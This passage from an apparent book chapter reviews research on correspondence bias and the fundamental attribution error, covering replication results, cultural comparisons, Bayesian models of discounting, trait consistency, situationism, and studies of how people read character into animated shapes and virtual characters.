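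Knowing about the situation can even create the bias by changing what the observer perceives, as it did for Snyder and Frankel's participants. Similarly, a listener who knows that terrorists forced a hostage to read an anti-American statement may hear more hostility in his voice than is there and conclude that he partly agrees with his captors.

A remedy for one of these causes may not work for another. If the passenger has never heard of the twenty-second rule, someone can tell her about it. If she knew about it but was distracted, a quiet moment would help more. If she thinks a decent clerk would ignore such a rule, she needs to learn how people behave when a manager is watching. Telling her about the rule before she reaches the counter might even make the clerk sound more abrupt to her. In the Castro experiments, participants knew about the assignment, so ignorance of it cannot explain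 the result, but wrong expectations and incomplete correction both could.

Many psychologists would add attention as a fifth cause. They think people attribute an event to whatever catches their attention, and that a person who is acting catches more of it than the background does. Gilbert and Malone doubt this. In the study most often cited for it, Taylor and Fiske (1975) seated observers so that they had a better view of one participant in a conversation than of the other. Observers thought the more visible participant had more influence on the conversation, but they were no more likely to attribute his behaviour to his character. Telling them to watch one participant made no difference either. Krull's results suggest that what observers are trying to find out matters more than where they look.

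### Seven thousand participants

Each group in Jones and Harris's first experiment had 10 to 15 people, and later researchers have failed to reproduce many findings from samples of that size. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) retested 28 published findings with participants in 36 countries and territories. Only 15 produced a statistically significant result in the original direction, and the median effect size fell from 0.60 to 0.15.

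Correspondence bias was the largest effect in the project. In this part, 7,197 participants read an essay for or against the death penalty by a student who had been assigned a side, then estimated the student's real attitude on a scale from 1 (against) to 15 (in favour). The average estimate was 10.98 when the essay argued in favour and 4.45 when it argued against, an effect of d = 1.82 (95% confidence interval 1.76 to 1.87).

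Unlike dz, d compares two groups of people. It is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group:

d = (10.98 − 4.45) ÷ 3.6 ≈ 1.8

With an effect of this size, someone who read the essay in favour would, about nine times out of ten, give a higher rating than someone who read the essay against. The difference was statistically significant in every sample.

Klein and colleagues also asked what the student would say about the death penalty if he could talk freely. Participants expected him to stay close to the side he had argued, with averages of 10.17 and 4.96. So when they rated his attitude, they were judging a tendency they expected to last beyond the assignment, not just describing the essay. The gap in estimated attitudes was wider among participants who found the essay more persuasive. They may have reasoned that it is hard to argue well for something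 you don't believe.

But every essay was assigned, so Many Labs 2 has no counterpart to the top row of the Castro table. The result would look the same whether participants ignored the assignment or the assignment halved an even larger inference. The project therefore shows that people draw strong inferences from constrained behaviour. The much smaller set of experiments in which some writers had a choice is still better evidence of how much the constraint matters.

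### Is this a Western habit?

The early experiments took place in the United States, and several researchers have suspected that people elsewhere pay more attention to the situation. For *Culture and the Development of Everyday Social Explanation* (1984), Joan Miller asked Americans in Chicago and Hindus in Mysore, India, to explain good and bad things that people they knew had done. American adults referred more to what the person was like and less to the circumstances than Indian adults did. This difference was much smaller among young children and grew with age, which suggests that people learn these ways of explaining behaviour.

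In *Culture and Cause*, Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng (1994) showed American and Chinese students cartoons of fish. A fish swimming ahead of a group could be leading the others or fleeing from them. The American students relied more on causes inside the fish to explain its movement, and the Chinese students more on causes outside it, but the two groups agreed about the movements of lifeless objects. Morris and Peng found a similar contrast between English-language and Chinese-language newspaper reports of the same murders.

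Both studies concern how people explain behaviour in general. In 2002, Yuri Miyamoto and Shinobu Kitayama tested correspondence bias itself, using assigned essays about the death penalty. Klein and colleagues later took their materials from that study. American students rated the two writers 10.82 and 3.30 on the 15-point scale (d = 2.47), while Japanese students rated them 9.27 and 7.02 (d = 0.74).

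The comparison included only about thirty Americans and slightly fewer Japanese, so the real difference could be far smaller than the averages suggest. The confidence interval for the Americans runs from 1.46 to 3.49 and the one for the Japanese from −0.12 to 1.59, so the two just overlap. People in East Asia do describe one another in terms of traits, though they tend to think of traits as easier to change and more closely tied to a person's relationships. Miyamoto and Kitayama did not claim that Japanese people lack the idea of a lasting disposition.

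In Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues found almost no difference between samples from more and less WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries. The effect was 1.81 in the WEIRD samples and 1.84 in the others.

Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, argue that this was a poor test of culture. The acronym was meant to remind psychologists how narrow their samples were, not to serve as a measure. Splitting the countries at the average score grouped Chile with Sweden but not Uruguay, and South Africa with China and India. About 39% of participants came from the United States, and the rest were mostly at universities or on a website for paid online work, so they probably had more in common with American students than their neighbours did. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues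 simulated a project with this design, they found that it was unlikely to detect real cultural differences. When they reanalysed the actual data with better measures of culture, the estimated differences grew slightly, but the conclusions stayed much the same.

Miyamoto and Kitayama's prediction about correspondence bias concerned Japanese and Americans, so an average over all "less WEIRD" countries, including Brazil, hardly tests it. The title of their reply, which is listed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Registered Replication Report*, calls the cultural differences "systematic and multifaceted". *Data Prepping*, an anonymous online attempt to rerun part of their analysis, found that the gap between the two essays differed in size between American and Japanese participants (p = 0.04) and between American and Chinese participants (p < 0.001). These tests don't show which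 country has the stronger bias. There were also only 38 Japanese participants, and the Chinese and American participants did not find the essays equally persuasive, which might affect the size of the bias. The result is too fragile to restore the original finding, but a pooled average can hide differences between particular countries.

Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides culture, so researchers have also tried to show that culture causes the differences. They used cultural priming, which means reminding people who know two cultures of one of them to see whether their thinking shifts. In 1997 Hong and colleagues showed students in Hong Kong either Chinese symbols such as the Great Wall, American ones such as Mickey Mouse, or pictures of clouds, and then showed them the fish. On a 12-point scale of confidence that the front fish was leading, students who had seen American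 symbols averaged 7.22 and those who had seen Chinese ones averaged 6.28. Because the pictures were assigned at random, the difference seemed to come from culture alone.

*Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?* (Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales, 2025) reports six preregistered experiments, with 2,671 participants in total, that tried to reproduce this effect. The experiments varied the pictures, the language and the participants' ages, but the effect did not appear. In the first experiment, the averages were 8.83 after American symbols and 8.66 after Chinese ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. Hong Kong has changed greatly since Britain handed it over to China in 1997, so the effect may have been real when it was first reported. The failures are also weak evidence about differences between people who grew up in different countries, but they remove the best experimental evidence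 that those differences are due to culture.

The essay results from outside the West suggest that correspondence bias is not limited to Western people. It is still unclear whether the bias is somewhat weaker in East Asia. Finding out would take a study with several hundred participants in each country and both chosen and assigned essays.

### Do people explain themselves differently?

If people overrate character when they explain what others do, they may be fairer to themselves, because they know more about their own situation. The clerk knows about his manager's rule, his bad night and the length of the queue. In 1971 Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that actors tend to explain their own behaviour by the situation, while observers tend to explain it by the actor's character. For decades, textbooks presented this actor-observer difference as well established.

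Bertram Malle (2006), in *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution*, combined the results of 173 published studies and found almost no asymmetry. The average effect ranged from d = −0.016 to d = 0.095, depending on how he scored the explanations, with positive values indicating a difference in the predicted direction. The upper figure is about a twentieth of the effect in Many Labs 2.

The measurements may be part of the trouble. Attribution researchers of the 1970s usually asked people how far "something about the person" or "something about the situation" had caused an act, and Gilbert and Malone consider such scales badly flawed. They compare the question to asking whether a golf ball rolled across the green because it was round or because someone hit it. The clerk could say that he was short with the passenger because of the queue, or because he wanted to get through the queue. The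 first answer counts as situational and the second as personal, though he means the same thing by both. Answers like these could hide a real difference between actors and observers.

Malle's result counts against the broader claim behind the fundamental attribution error, that people have a general preference for explaining others' behaviour by their character. Such a preference should appear when researchers compare how people explain others with how they explain themselves. The result is compatible with the essay experiments, because Jones and Harris compared what observers concluded about writers with and without a choice, and never asked the writers to explain themselves.

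The difference did appear in some circumstances, and the clearest pattern depended on whether the event was good or bad. For bad events, people blamed the situation more when explaining themselves and character more when explaining others. For good events, the pattern reversed. So the passenger may well blame her own sharp tone on the two-hour delay and the clerk's on his personality. But if each of them had gone out of their way to help a stranger that morning, she would be more likely to attribute her own kindness to her character and his to the situation.

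## Is inferring a trait from constrained behaviour a mistake?

Psychologists call it an error to infer a writer's opinion from an assigned essay because doing so breaks the discounting rule as Gilbert and Malone state it. If an order is enough to make someone write an essay in favour of Castro, he would have written it whatever he believed, so a reader cannot learn his opinion from it.

Behaviour reveals nothing about a person's traits when an order is enough to produce it by itself. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, compare such cases to a light bulb that stays dark during a power cut, which is no reason to think the bulb is broken. They accept that a pro-Castro essay written at gunpoint in a Cuban prison would reveal nothing about its author's politics, but they doubt that exam questions and debate coaches compel people that strongly.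 When Sherman told students to write in favour of a controversial school policy, only about two thirds did so. If some people refuse, and most of them disagree with the assigned position, a finished essay is some evidence that its writer agrees with it.

Kelley's discounting principle allows people to infer a trait from constrained behaviour in some cases. Walker and colleagues point out that Kelley expected people to dismiss one cause completely only if the other could produce the effect by itself. Later researchers often treated complete discounting as correct in every case.

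### How much should an assigned essay change the reader's mind?

Suppose a lecturer tells 200 university students, 100 who favour a new policy and 100 who oppose it, to write an essay defending it. Of the supporters, 95 hand one in. Of the opponents, 70 do, and the other 30 refuse or write something else. A student picked at random from the 200 has a 50% chance of being a supporter. If we know that the student wrote one of the 165 essays, the chance rises to 95 in 165, or about 58%.

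This is an application of Bayes' rule, which states how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

P(supporter, given the essay) = (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.58

If everyone complies, the probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70 both become 1, and the answer stays at 50%. The traditional rule is therefore a special case of Bayes' rule that applies when everyone complies.

Michael Morris and Richard Larrick (1995) used this kind of calculation to re-examine whether the inference is a mistake. They repeated the Castro experiment and also asked participants to estimate probabilities, such as how likely an opponent of Castro was to write in his favour when told to. According to Walker and colleagues, the participants' conclusions about the writer were consistent with their own estimates. On average they expected 85% of people to comply, and someone who believes that should infer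 something about the writer from the essay.

Jones and Harris's participants may still have inferred too much. Suppose that 95% of the students at the imaginary university would argue for their own side if they had the choice. The chance that a writer is a supporter would then be 95% after a freely chosen essay in favour and 5% after one against, a gap of 90 points. For assigned essays, the chances are about 58% and 42%, a gap of about 15 points. Assigning the side should therefore shrink the gap to about a sixth of its size, but in the Castro experiments it shrank only to about half. To justify that smaller reduction, a reader would have to believe that only about 36% of opponents do as the lecturer tells them.

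Ratings of an attitude are not probabilities, so this comparison is rough. The essay may also contain other clues, such as how well the writer argues. Still, the calculation shows that the observer is right to let an assigned essay affect her judgement, though she may let it affect her too much.

### The museum and the donation jar

People are not simply for or against something, and orders can be gentle or fierce. Walker and colleagues therefore extended Morris and Larrick's approach to causes that vary in strength. Their example is a museum visitor who may put $5 in a donation jar. If *a* is the probability that she gives, the model is:

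log(a ÷ (1 − a)) = situation + disposition

The left side is the log-odds of giving, which is zero when giving and not giving are equally likely. Positive numbers on the right make giving more likely, and negative numbers make it less likely. A visitor with a disposition of 1 in a situation with no pressure (0) has log-odds of 1 and gives 73% of the time. If 92% of such visitors give when a museum guide is watching the jar, their log-odds are about 2.5, so the guide's presence adds about 1.5.

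An observer sees the situation and the donation, and has to work backwards to the visitor's generosity. She starts from what she knows about visitors in general. Walker and colleagues worked this out for a population with an average disposition of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| The visitor gives although or because ... | Situation | How often an average visitor would give | Estimated generosity after she gives |
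|---|---|---|---|
| the jar is missing | −3 | 5% | 0.75 |
| nothing pushes her either way | 0 | 50% | 0.39 |
| the guide pleads that the museum may close | 3 | 95% | 0.08 |

The estimate is above average in every row, though only slightly in the last. Pressure to give makes a donation weaker evidence of generosity, but it is still some evidence unless nobody could refuse.

The same model also accounts for a finding that is hard to reconcile with the idea that people ignore the situation. Edward Jones and three colleagues (1971) gave participants strong or weak essays for or against legalising marijuana. When the writer had chosen the side, participants took a weak essay in favour as a sign of mild support. When the side was assigned, they rated writers of weak essays in favour as less favourable to legalisation than writers of weak essays against. Walker and colleagues compare this to reading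 a lukewarm letter of recommendation. Almost anyone will write a letter when asked, so the reader learns most from how enthusiastic it is. To find the essay weak by comparison, participants must have had some idea of what the assignment would normally produce.

Jones's group also told some participants beforehand that the writer was generally conservative or liberal. An essay that fitted this description changed their opinion of him little, whether or not he had chosen which side to argue. An essay that contradicted it changed their opinion more, especially if he had chosen freely. The model reproduces this pattern too.

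### Blaming the situation when the person is known

If people have a general tendency to overrate character, we would expect them not to look for outside pressure when they already know that a writer's opinions explain what he wrote. Quattrone (1982), in *Overattribution and unit formation*, tested this prediction in two experiments with 112 students. He reversed the Castro design by telling readers what the writer thought and asking them about the situation.

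*The Role of Applicability in the Emergence of the Overattribution Bias* (Leyens, Yzerbyt and Corneille, 1996) describes Quattrone's procedure. Quattrone first drew participants' attention to how an experimenter's wishes can influence people. Participants then read an essay for or against legalising marijuana by someone who had been free to choose which side to take. Half were told that the writer had no opinion on the issue, and half that he firmly believed what he had written. On a scale from −15 (pressure to oppose) to 15 (pressure to favour), even the second group reported that the writer had been under some pressure towards the side he took.

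They underestimated character, or at least did not attribute the whole essay to it. This fits the reversal that Krueger describes, but it fits poorly with the fundamental attribution error as Ross defined it. The model of Walker and colleagues can account for the result without extra explanation. In that model, behaviour is the sum of situation and disposition, so an observer who knows one of them should always attribute part of the act to the other. For example, if a generous friend gives money while the guide is watching, the guide's presence probably influenced the gift.

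Quattrone himself explained the result much as Krueger does, arguing that people start from what they attend to first and then correct too little. This explanation also predicts errors in both directions, so the result counts against the idea that people are especially prone to overlook situations, but it doesn't show that they reason correctly. Only the readers inferred such pressure, not the people who wrote the essays, which is easier to explain if observers lack information.

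### What the model leaves unshown

Walker and colleagues wanted to show that people's judgements have the pattern good reasoning would produce. They did not fit the model to each experiment, since that would have required knowing how participants turned their beliefs into numbers on a scale. For the Castro essays, they assumed that a neutral student would comply with the assignment 88% of the time, and that attitudes had a standard deviation of 2.5. A student one standard deviation on the opposing side would then have log-odds of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and would comply only 38% of the time, close to the 36% in the simpler example. In both calculations, a gap of about half makes sense only if the observer expects typical opponents to refuse more often than not.

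Sherman's study suggests that many people wrongly expect this. About three quarters of his students predicted they would refuse, but about two thirds of those who had made no prediction complied. If we treat these students as opponents of the policy and assume, as before, that supporters comply 95% of the time, an observer who knows the real rate should put the chance that a writer is a supporter at 59%. An observer who thinks only a quarter of opponents comply will put it at 79%, reasoning correctly from a false belief. According to Gilbert and Malone, compliance is usually higher than it was in Sherman's study, which would make the essay even weaker evidence of the writer's view.

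A person can therefore reason well from a false belief about situations and still misjudge the writer. Walker and colleagues see this as a misjudgement of one kind of situation rather than a flaw in how people reason about each other. They concede that observers could produce the same results by making two mistakes, wrongly believing that the order was irresistible and then failing to discount the essay as that belief requires. They prefer the explanation without mistakes because it is simpler.

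Other experiments weaken the argument from simplicity. Leyens and colleagues found that the bias depended on how the experimenter introduced the task. People tend to explain views on euthanasia by personality, and with an essay on that topic the bias appeared only when the instructions stressed personality. They explain views on the closing of British mines by social background, and there the bias appeared only when the instructions stressed social and economic background. An instruction about personality does not change how many opponents of euthanasia would comply with an order, so it should not affect a reader who is only weighing probabilities, though she might take it as a hint that there is something to find.

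Leyens and colleagues also describe a 1985 study by Philip Tetlock in which participants expected to have to justify their judgements to someone. The bias almost vanished if they knew this before reading the essay, but not if they learned it afterwards. In experiments by Gilbert, Pelham and Krull, mentally busy people made no allowance for a situation that others took into account. Walker and colleagues leave such studies aside, arguing that they test how people reach a judgement and not whether it is biased. But busy and unhurried observers reached different conclusions from the same evidence, so at least one group must have departed from the ideal.

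Discounting also looks inconsistent outside the essay experiments. Fischhoff and Shaklee (1977), in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, found that mentioning a second possible cause of an event did not make people doubt the first. They doubted it only when told that the second had definitely influenced the event. By that standard, the notice about the twenty-second rule is not enough to excuse the clerk, and the passenger would need to believe that he was following the rule when he spoke to her.

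Funder (1987) distinguished an error, a departure from a theorist's model in the laboratory, from a mistake, a wrong judgement about the world. Errors help researchers study how judgement works, much as visual illusions help them study sight. But nobody can say whether Jones and Harris's participants made a mistake, because the experimenters had made up the writers. Walker and Edward Vul came closer to testing for mistakes in 2021, using a game of throwing coins into containers. One group estimated how many people would hit a shot glass or a paddling pool from a given distance, and another judged the skill of players who hit or missed. The second group's judgements fitted the first group's estimates, as the model requires, although the researchers did not know how often average players would really hit.

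The quiz game is the best evidence that this inference can be a real mistake, because the roles were assigned at random, so neither group was brighter on average. Walker and colleagues say their model does not yet cover the game, because the observer has to judge two people at once.

### Is there a trait to infer?

An observer can use a compliance rate to judge whether an essay is evidence of an opinion, but not whether people have the lasting tendencies that trait words describe. If the clerk's manner on Tuesday has no bearing on his manner on Friday, calling him a rude man is a mistake even if nobody ordered him to be curt.

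In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that behaviour varies far more from one setting to another than the idea of a trait suggests. When researchers measured the same people's behaviour in two settings, the correlation was seldom above 0.3. In one of the oldest studies, published in the 1920s, researchers gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to lie, cheat and steal. A child who cheated on a test was only slightly more likely than others to take money left lying around. Many psychologists concluded that traits existed mainly in the minds of observers.

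Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a correlation between two single acts is the wrong test. Anyone may be abrupt on a given day because of a headache or a long queue. These effects mostly cancel out over many days, so an average reveals more about the person than any single act. Diener and Larsen report in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (1984) that Epstein found that reliability increased with the number of occasions, for several kinds of response.

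If *r* is the correlation between two single occasions and *k* the number of occasions averaged, the reliability of the average is:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here reliability means the expected correlation between that average and the average of another *k* occasions. For *r* = 0.2, it is 0.5 with four occasions, 0.71 with ten, and about 0.86 (5 ÷ 5.8) with 25. The formula works because the person's lasting tendency affects every observation, while the accidents differ each time. With a correlation of 0.2, a fifth of the variance on one occasion comes from lasting differences between people and four fifths from everything else. Averaging 25 occasions leaves the variance from lasting differences unchanged and divides the rest by 25.

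Rushton (1983) applied this principle to twelve areas of developmental research where low correlations had caused doubt, including the consistency of moral character. But averaging does not make single acts easier to predict. Someone who knew the clerk's average manner over 25 encounters could predict his average over the next 25 very well, but her predictions of the 26th encounter would correlate only about 0.42 with what he did. So Mischel could be right about the next act and Epstein about the long run.

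Suppose the one time the passenger saw the clerk, he was two standard deviations ruder than the average clerk. If the correlation between occasions is 0.2, her best guess is that he will be 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations ruder than average in his next encounter. She would be right to expect him to be a little ruder than other clerks, but not as rude as he was the first time. Ziva Kunda and Richard Nisbett found in 1986 that people greatly overestimate how well one social act predicts another, and underestimate how much more they could learn from many acts. This is better evidence of a mistake than the essay experiments, because researchers can compare people's expectations with how consistently others behave.

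The formula also assumes that all the occasions measure the same tendency. Watching a clerk at one ticket counter for twenty-five mornings may reliably show how he behaves there, but not how he treats his neighbours. Mischel and Philip Peake made this objection in 1982, using a study of conscientiousness among students at Carleton College. They averaged each kind of behaviour, such as attending lectures or keeping tidy notes, over repeated observations. The students were fairly consistent over time in each kind, but the average correlation between different kinds was still only about 0.13. Epstein's argument therefore works well for stability over time and less well for cross-situational consistency, the degree to which differences between people in one setting recur in another.

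### Traits as distributions

William Fleeson tried to accommodate both sides by recording how people acted in daily life. In studies he published in 2001, participants reported several times a day, for two or three weeks, how talkative, organised or friendly they had just been. Each person's reports formed a distribution, with a typical level and a wide spread around it. *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?* summarises the work as showing that everyone sooner or later displays the whole range of behaviour, so even quiet people are sometimes as outgoing as extraverts usually are. But each person's average hardly changed from one week to the next.

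*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports that, for the Big Five, the five broad traits that most personality questionnaires measure, between 18% and 33% of the variance in momentary behaviour and feeling lies between people. The rest lies within the same person at different times. The between-person share can be read as the correlation between two random moments in someone's life, so the 0.2 in the worked example is realistic. *How Stable, Really?* finds that people remain moderately consistent over much longer periods and become more so as they age.

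Fleeson's participants reported their own behaviour, and someone who thinks of herself as organised may report an organised afternoon because it fits her self-image. This would make the averages look steadier than the behaviour was. The wide spread in each person's reports is harder to explain this way, because a fixed self-image should have narrowed it.

A trait word used in this sense describes the middle of a person's distribution of behaviour. "He is a rude man" would mean that he is rude more often than most people, though he may often be polite. Almost anybody could give one curt reply.

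### The philosophers' case against character

Several philosophers have drawn a more radical conclusion. Gilbert Harman argued in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999) that people believe in character because they commit the fundamental attribution error, and that there may be no character traits in the ordinary sense. John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), defended a more limited claim, usually called situationism. On his account, someone with a virtue such as compassion should show it reliably in many settings, even when doing so is inconvenient. In experiments, small changes in the setting strongly affect whether people act compassionately, so few people can have compassion in that sense. Doris allows for "local" traits, such as being honest in exams, that hold only in a narrow kind of setting.

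Both relied on experiments like John Darley and Daniel Batson's 1973 study, in which theology students walked to another building to give a talk, in some cases about the Good Samaritan. On the way, they passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those who believed they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with only 10% of those who believed they were late. Both also relied on a 1972 study in which people who had just found a coin in a phone booth were far more likely to help a stranger pick up dropped papers. Later attempts to reproduce the coin result failed, so it should carry little weight.

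The argument is about consistency, but each theology student met the man in the doorway only once. The experiment can therefore show that hurry matters on average, but not whether the same students would stop on another day. Social psychologists also tend to report that a situation had an effect without comparing the size of that effect with the effect of a trait. Personality psychologists quoted in Bet On It's *The Not-So Fundamental Attribution Error* have challenged the claim that situations influence behaviour more than traits do. In 1983, Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments, including Milgram's and the one with the theology students, into correlations. These were about 0.4, little higher than the figures that had led people to give up on traits.

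This is a good answer to Harman, because stable averages are hard to explain if people have no lasting tendencies. It is a weaker answer to Doris, because someone who is kinder than most over a month may still walk past a groaning man when she is late, and few people would call her reliably compassionate. Some defenders of virtue reply that virtue was always supposed to be rare, which fits the data. But that reply doesn't help the passenger, who wants to describe an ordinary clerk.

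Other philosophers question how researchers decide what counts as consistent. Gopal Sreenivasan (2002) pointed out that a child who pockets some loose change may not think of it as stealing, in which case it doesn't conflict with her honesty about other things. Rachana Kamtekar (2004) argued that a virtue is a way of reasoning about what a situation calls for, so a person of good character should act differently in different settings. Mischel's later work with Yuichi Shoda gave this some support. At a summer camp, they found children who reliably lashed out when other children teased them but not when adults scolded them, and others who did the opposite. Two such children could have the same average level of aggression, so a counsellor who knew only that average wouldn't know when to expect trouble from either of them.

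### Is "person or situation" a false choice?

It can be hard to divide behaviour between a person and a situation. At the camp, for example, the teasing mattered because of what those children were like. Walker and colleagues summarise a similar argument that John Sabini and two colleagues (2001) made about the Castro essays. A student who defends Castro on instructions also has a disposition, perhaps a wish to please the experimenter, while a student who refuses has a stronger wish to say what he thinks. One could therefore ask which of the writer's dispositions the order brought out, rather than whether the order or the person produced the essay.

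This is right about causes, but the distinction is still useful. Nearly everyone wants to please an experimenter to some extent, so learning that this writer does tells us little about him in particular. Trait words are mostly useful for telling people apart, and an act that most people would perform in the same setting is poor evidence of how one person differs from others, wherever its causes lie.

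Bertram Malle has a more fundamental objection, which draws on Heider's distinction between what people do on purpose and what merely happens. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, contrast "Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well" with "Anne was nervous about her results because she wanted to do well." Wanting to do well was Anne's reason for studying, something she had in mind when she decided to do it, but it simply caused her nervousness. A scale running from person to situation would put both explanations in the same place.

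People also explain deliberate acts by citing what led to the person's reasons. Someone may say that Kim did not vote because she is lazy, without suggesting that Kim thought, "I am lazy, so I shall stay at home." Her laziness is part of the background to her decision. A family with no interest in politics can be part of that background too, although it belongs to her surroundings and is not a trait. Reasons can likewise mention the person ("he wanted a promotion") or the world ("a project was due"). Knobe and Malle therefore argue that the concept of a "person attribution" is not useful in research on how actors and observers differ.

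In Malle's earlier meta-analysis, the traditional difference between actors and observers was close to zero overall, but 0.32 in the 20 studies that let people explain behaviour in their own words. Malle and colleagues therefore ran six more such studies. They found no sign of the traditional difference, but people chose between reasons and background causes differently when explaining their own behaviour and other people's, as Malle's theory predicts. Some of the earlier difference may have come from how researchers sorted the answers.

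These results concern how people explain an act. *Attributions as behavior explanations* points out that psychologists also use "attribution" to mean inferring a trait from an act. Malle's criticism doesn't affect the Bayesian example, which depends only on whether supporters are more likely than opponents to write the essay. That comparison doesn't require dividing causes into inner and outer ones.

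The clerk's reason for being brief may be more useful to the passenger than either a trait or a list of pressures. If he wanted the queue to move, she can expect him to be more patient when nobody is waiting, but if he dislikes being asked things, he will be just as brief when the station is empty.

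## Do people see character in moving shapes and virtual characters?

People who watch triangles move about on a screen will explain why each one moved and, if asked, describe what sort of person it is. They do this even though a triangle, unlike a ticket clerk, has no reasons for an observer to guess rightly or wrongly.

### A bully, a hero and a frightened circle

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed people a stop-motion film of about two and a half minutes in which a large cardboard triangle, a small one and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They found a purely geometrical description too hard to follow, so they summarised the plot in human terms, with the rectangle as a house. The large triangle comes out of the house and fights the small one while the disc goes inside. The large triangle follows the disc in and chases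 it. Then the small triangle opens the door, the disc gets out, and together they shut the large triangle in. It escapes, chases them twice round the house and, after they have gone, breaks down the walls.

Heider and Simmel asked a first group of 34 undergraduates, all women, to write down what happened. Only one described it in geometric terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the shapes as living things, nearly always people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story.

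The trait judgements come mainly from a second group of 36, whom Heider and Simmel told to treat the movements as the actions of people. Their questionnaire began with "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" All but one answered with a word such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". Seventeen thought the small triangle was brave or defiant, and 13 thought it was clever or sly. Twenty-seven thought the disc was timid or dependent, and 22 took it for a woman.

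Since the questionnaire asked what kind of person each shape was, these answers do not show that viewers would have thought about character unprompted. One member of the first group wrote of a "villain" and a "big bully" without being asked about character, but Heider and Simmel did not report how many others did the same.

They expected opinions of the large triangle to depend on why it fought, because even an average man can become aggressive when provoked. But viewers almost always called it a bully, including those who thought the other two shapes had teased it first. This looks like correspondence bias, but only two viewers mentioned teasing, and they also saw the large triangle keep hitting the small one after it had stopped moving and was up against the wall, which would make a person seem vicious too, whoever started the fight.

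Some of these impressions depend on simple features of the movement. When the large triangle reaches the small one and stops, and the small one immediately moves off in the same direction, viewers see the large triangle hit the small one. When the film runs backwards, they see the small triangle hit the large one. But they see the figures move the door whichever way the film runs, because the door never moves unless a figure is touching it.

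When two figures move one behind the other without touching, the one in front may be leading or the one behind may be chasing. A third group of 44 women watched the whole film in reverse, and nine of them gave a definite account of such a scene. Four thought the small triangle and the disc were chasing the large triangle, and three of those four described the large triangle as timid, cowardly or cautious. The other five thought it was leading, and described it as a bully or as a man of initiative showing his house to possible tenants or buyers. Viewers therefore inferred opposite traits from the same movement, depending on whether they thought the large triangle was being chased or was leading.

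All but two members of this group still saw human actions, but their stories had little in common. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill. In another, it was a father quarrelling with his wife about their child. Unless the film has a clear plot, people seem to agree much more about whether the shapes represent people than about what those people are like.

### Alive, after something, or timid?

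Judging that a shape is alive, that it has a goal and that it has a trait are different judgements. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* illustrates the first two with two circles. If a red circle runs into a green one and the green one moves, people see a collision. If the green circle moves away just before the red one arrives, both look alive, and the red one seems to want to catch the green one, which seems to want to escape.

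The circles in this example seem both alive and goal-directed, but a speck that wanders and changes speed may look alive even though nobody can tell what its goal is. A viewer can also see the green circle as trying to escape without judging it timid, because any circle might flee from that red one. A viewer who calls it timid expects it to flee more readily than other circles do, or from things that others would ignore.

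Heider and Simmel suggested why people might go from inferring goals to inferring traits. Movements change from moment to moment, motives last longer, and traits last longer still, so inferring a motive and then a trait gives the viewer something steadier to connect the events with. They compared this to looking out of a moving train, where the shifting views make sense only in relation to distant objects that stay still. Heider later based his theory of attribution on the same idea.

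But the viewers never had to predict anything. They could have called the triangle a bully to summarise what it had just done, without expecting it to act the same way in a second film. Heider and Simmel also had no comparison group that watched human actors perform the same plot. As *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out, many later researchers kept using the original film, so much of this research depends on one story that two psychologists composed. Viewers may have been working out what the film's makers meant them to see, as audiences of cartoons do.

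### Do infants prefer a helpful shape?

Infants have seen few cartoons, so testing them can help show whether people judge shapes only because they have learned how stories work. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom tested babies of six and ten months. The babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. Sometimes a second shape, the helper, pushed it up from below, and sometimes a third, the hinderer, pushed it back down. After the babies had watched both events several times, an experimenter offered them the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of the 16 older babies and all 12 of the younger ones reached for the helper.

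Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that babies evaluate others by how they treat a third party. In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that babies like bouncing and preferred the helper because they had seen it just before the climber reached the top and bounced up and down.

The largest test so far found no preference for the helper, so it supports neither account. For *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 37 laboratories followed the same procedure and obtained usable data from more than 500 infants, about half of whom chose the helper. The report concludes that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, appears later or does not exist. The study used only the hill scene, and infants might still prefer the helper in other scenes. But the original finding is now only weak evidence that babies judge the character of shapes.

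Even a reliable preference for the helper would not have shown that babies infer traits. A baby might reach for the helper because the helper had just been part of something pleasant, without expecting it to help again.

### Making a character look outgoing

Designers of virtual characters start from the trait and look for movements that will convey it, mostly drawing on research on people. Extraverts tend to talk faster than introverts and make larger gestures, further from the body, so a designer who wants an outgoing character speeds up its speech and widens its arm movements. If the character also smiles and uses friendly words, it is hard to know which cue viewers are responding to.

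In *Two Techniques for Assessing Virtual Agent Personality*, Liu, Tolins and colleagues tested gesture and posture alone. They edited recorded human movements to make two 15-second clips of the same figure, with its face covered and no speech. In one clip the figure leaned forward and made quick, wide gestures high up and away from its body. In the other it leaned back and made slow, narrow gestures close to its body.

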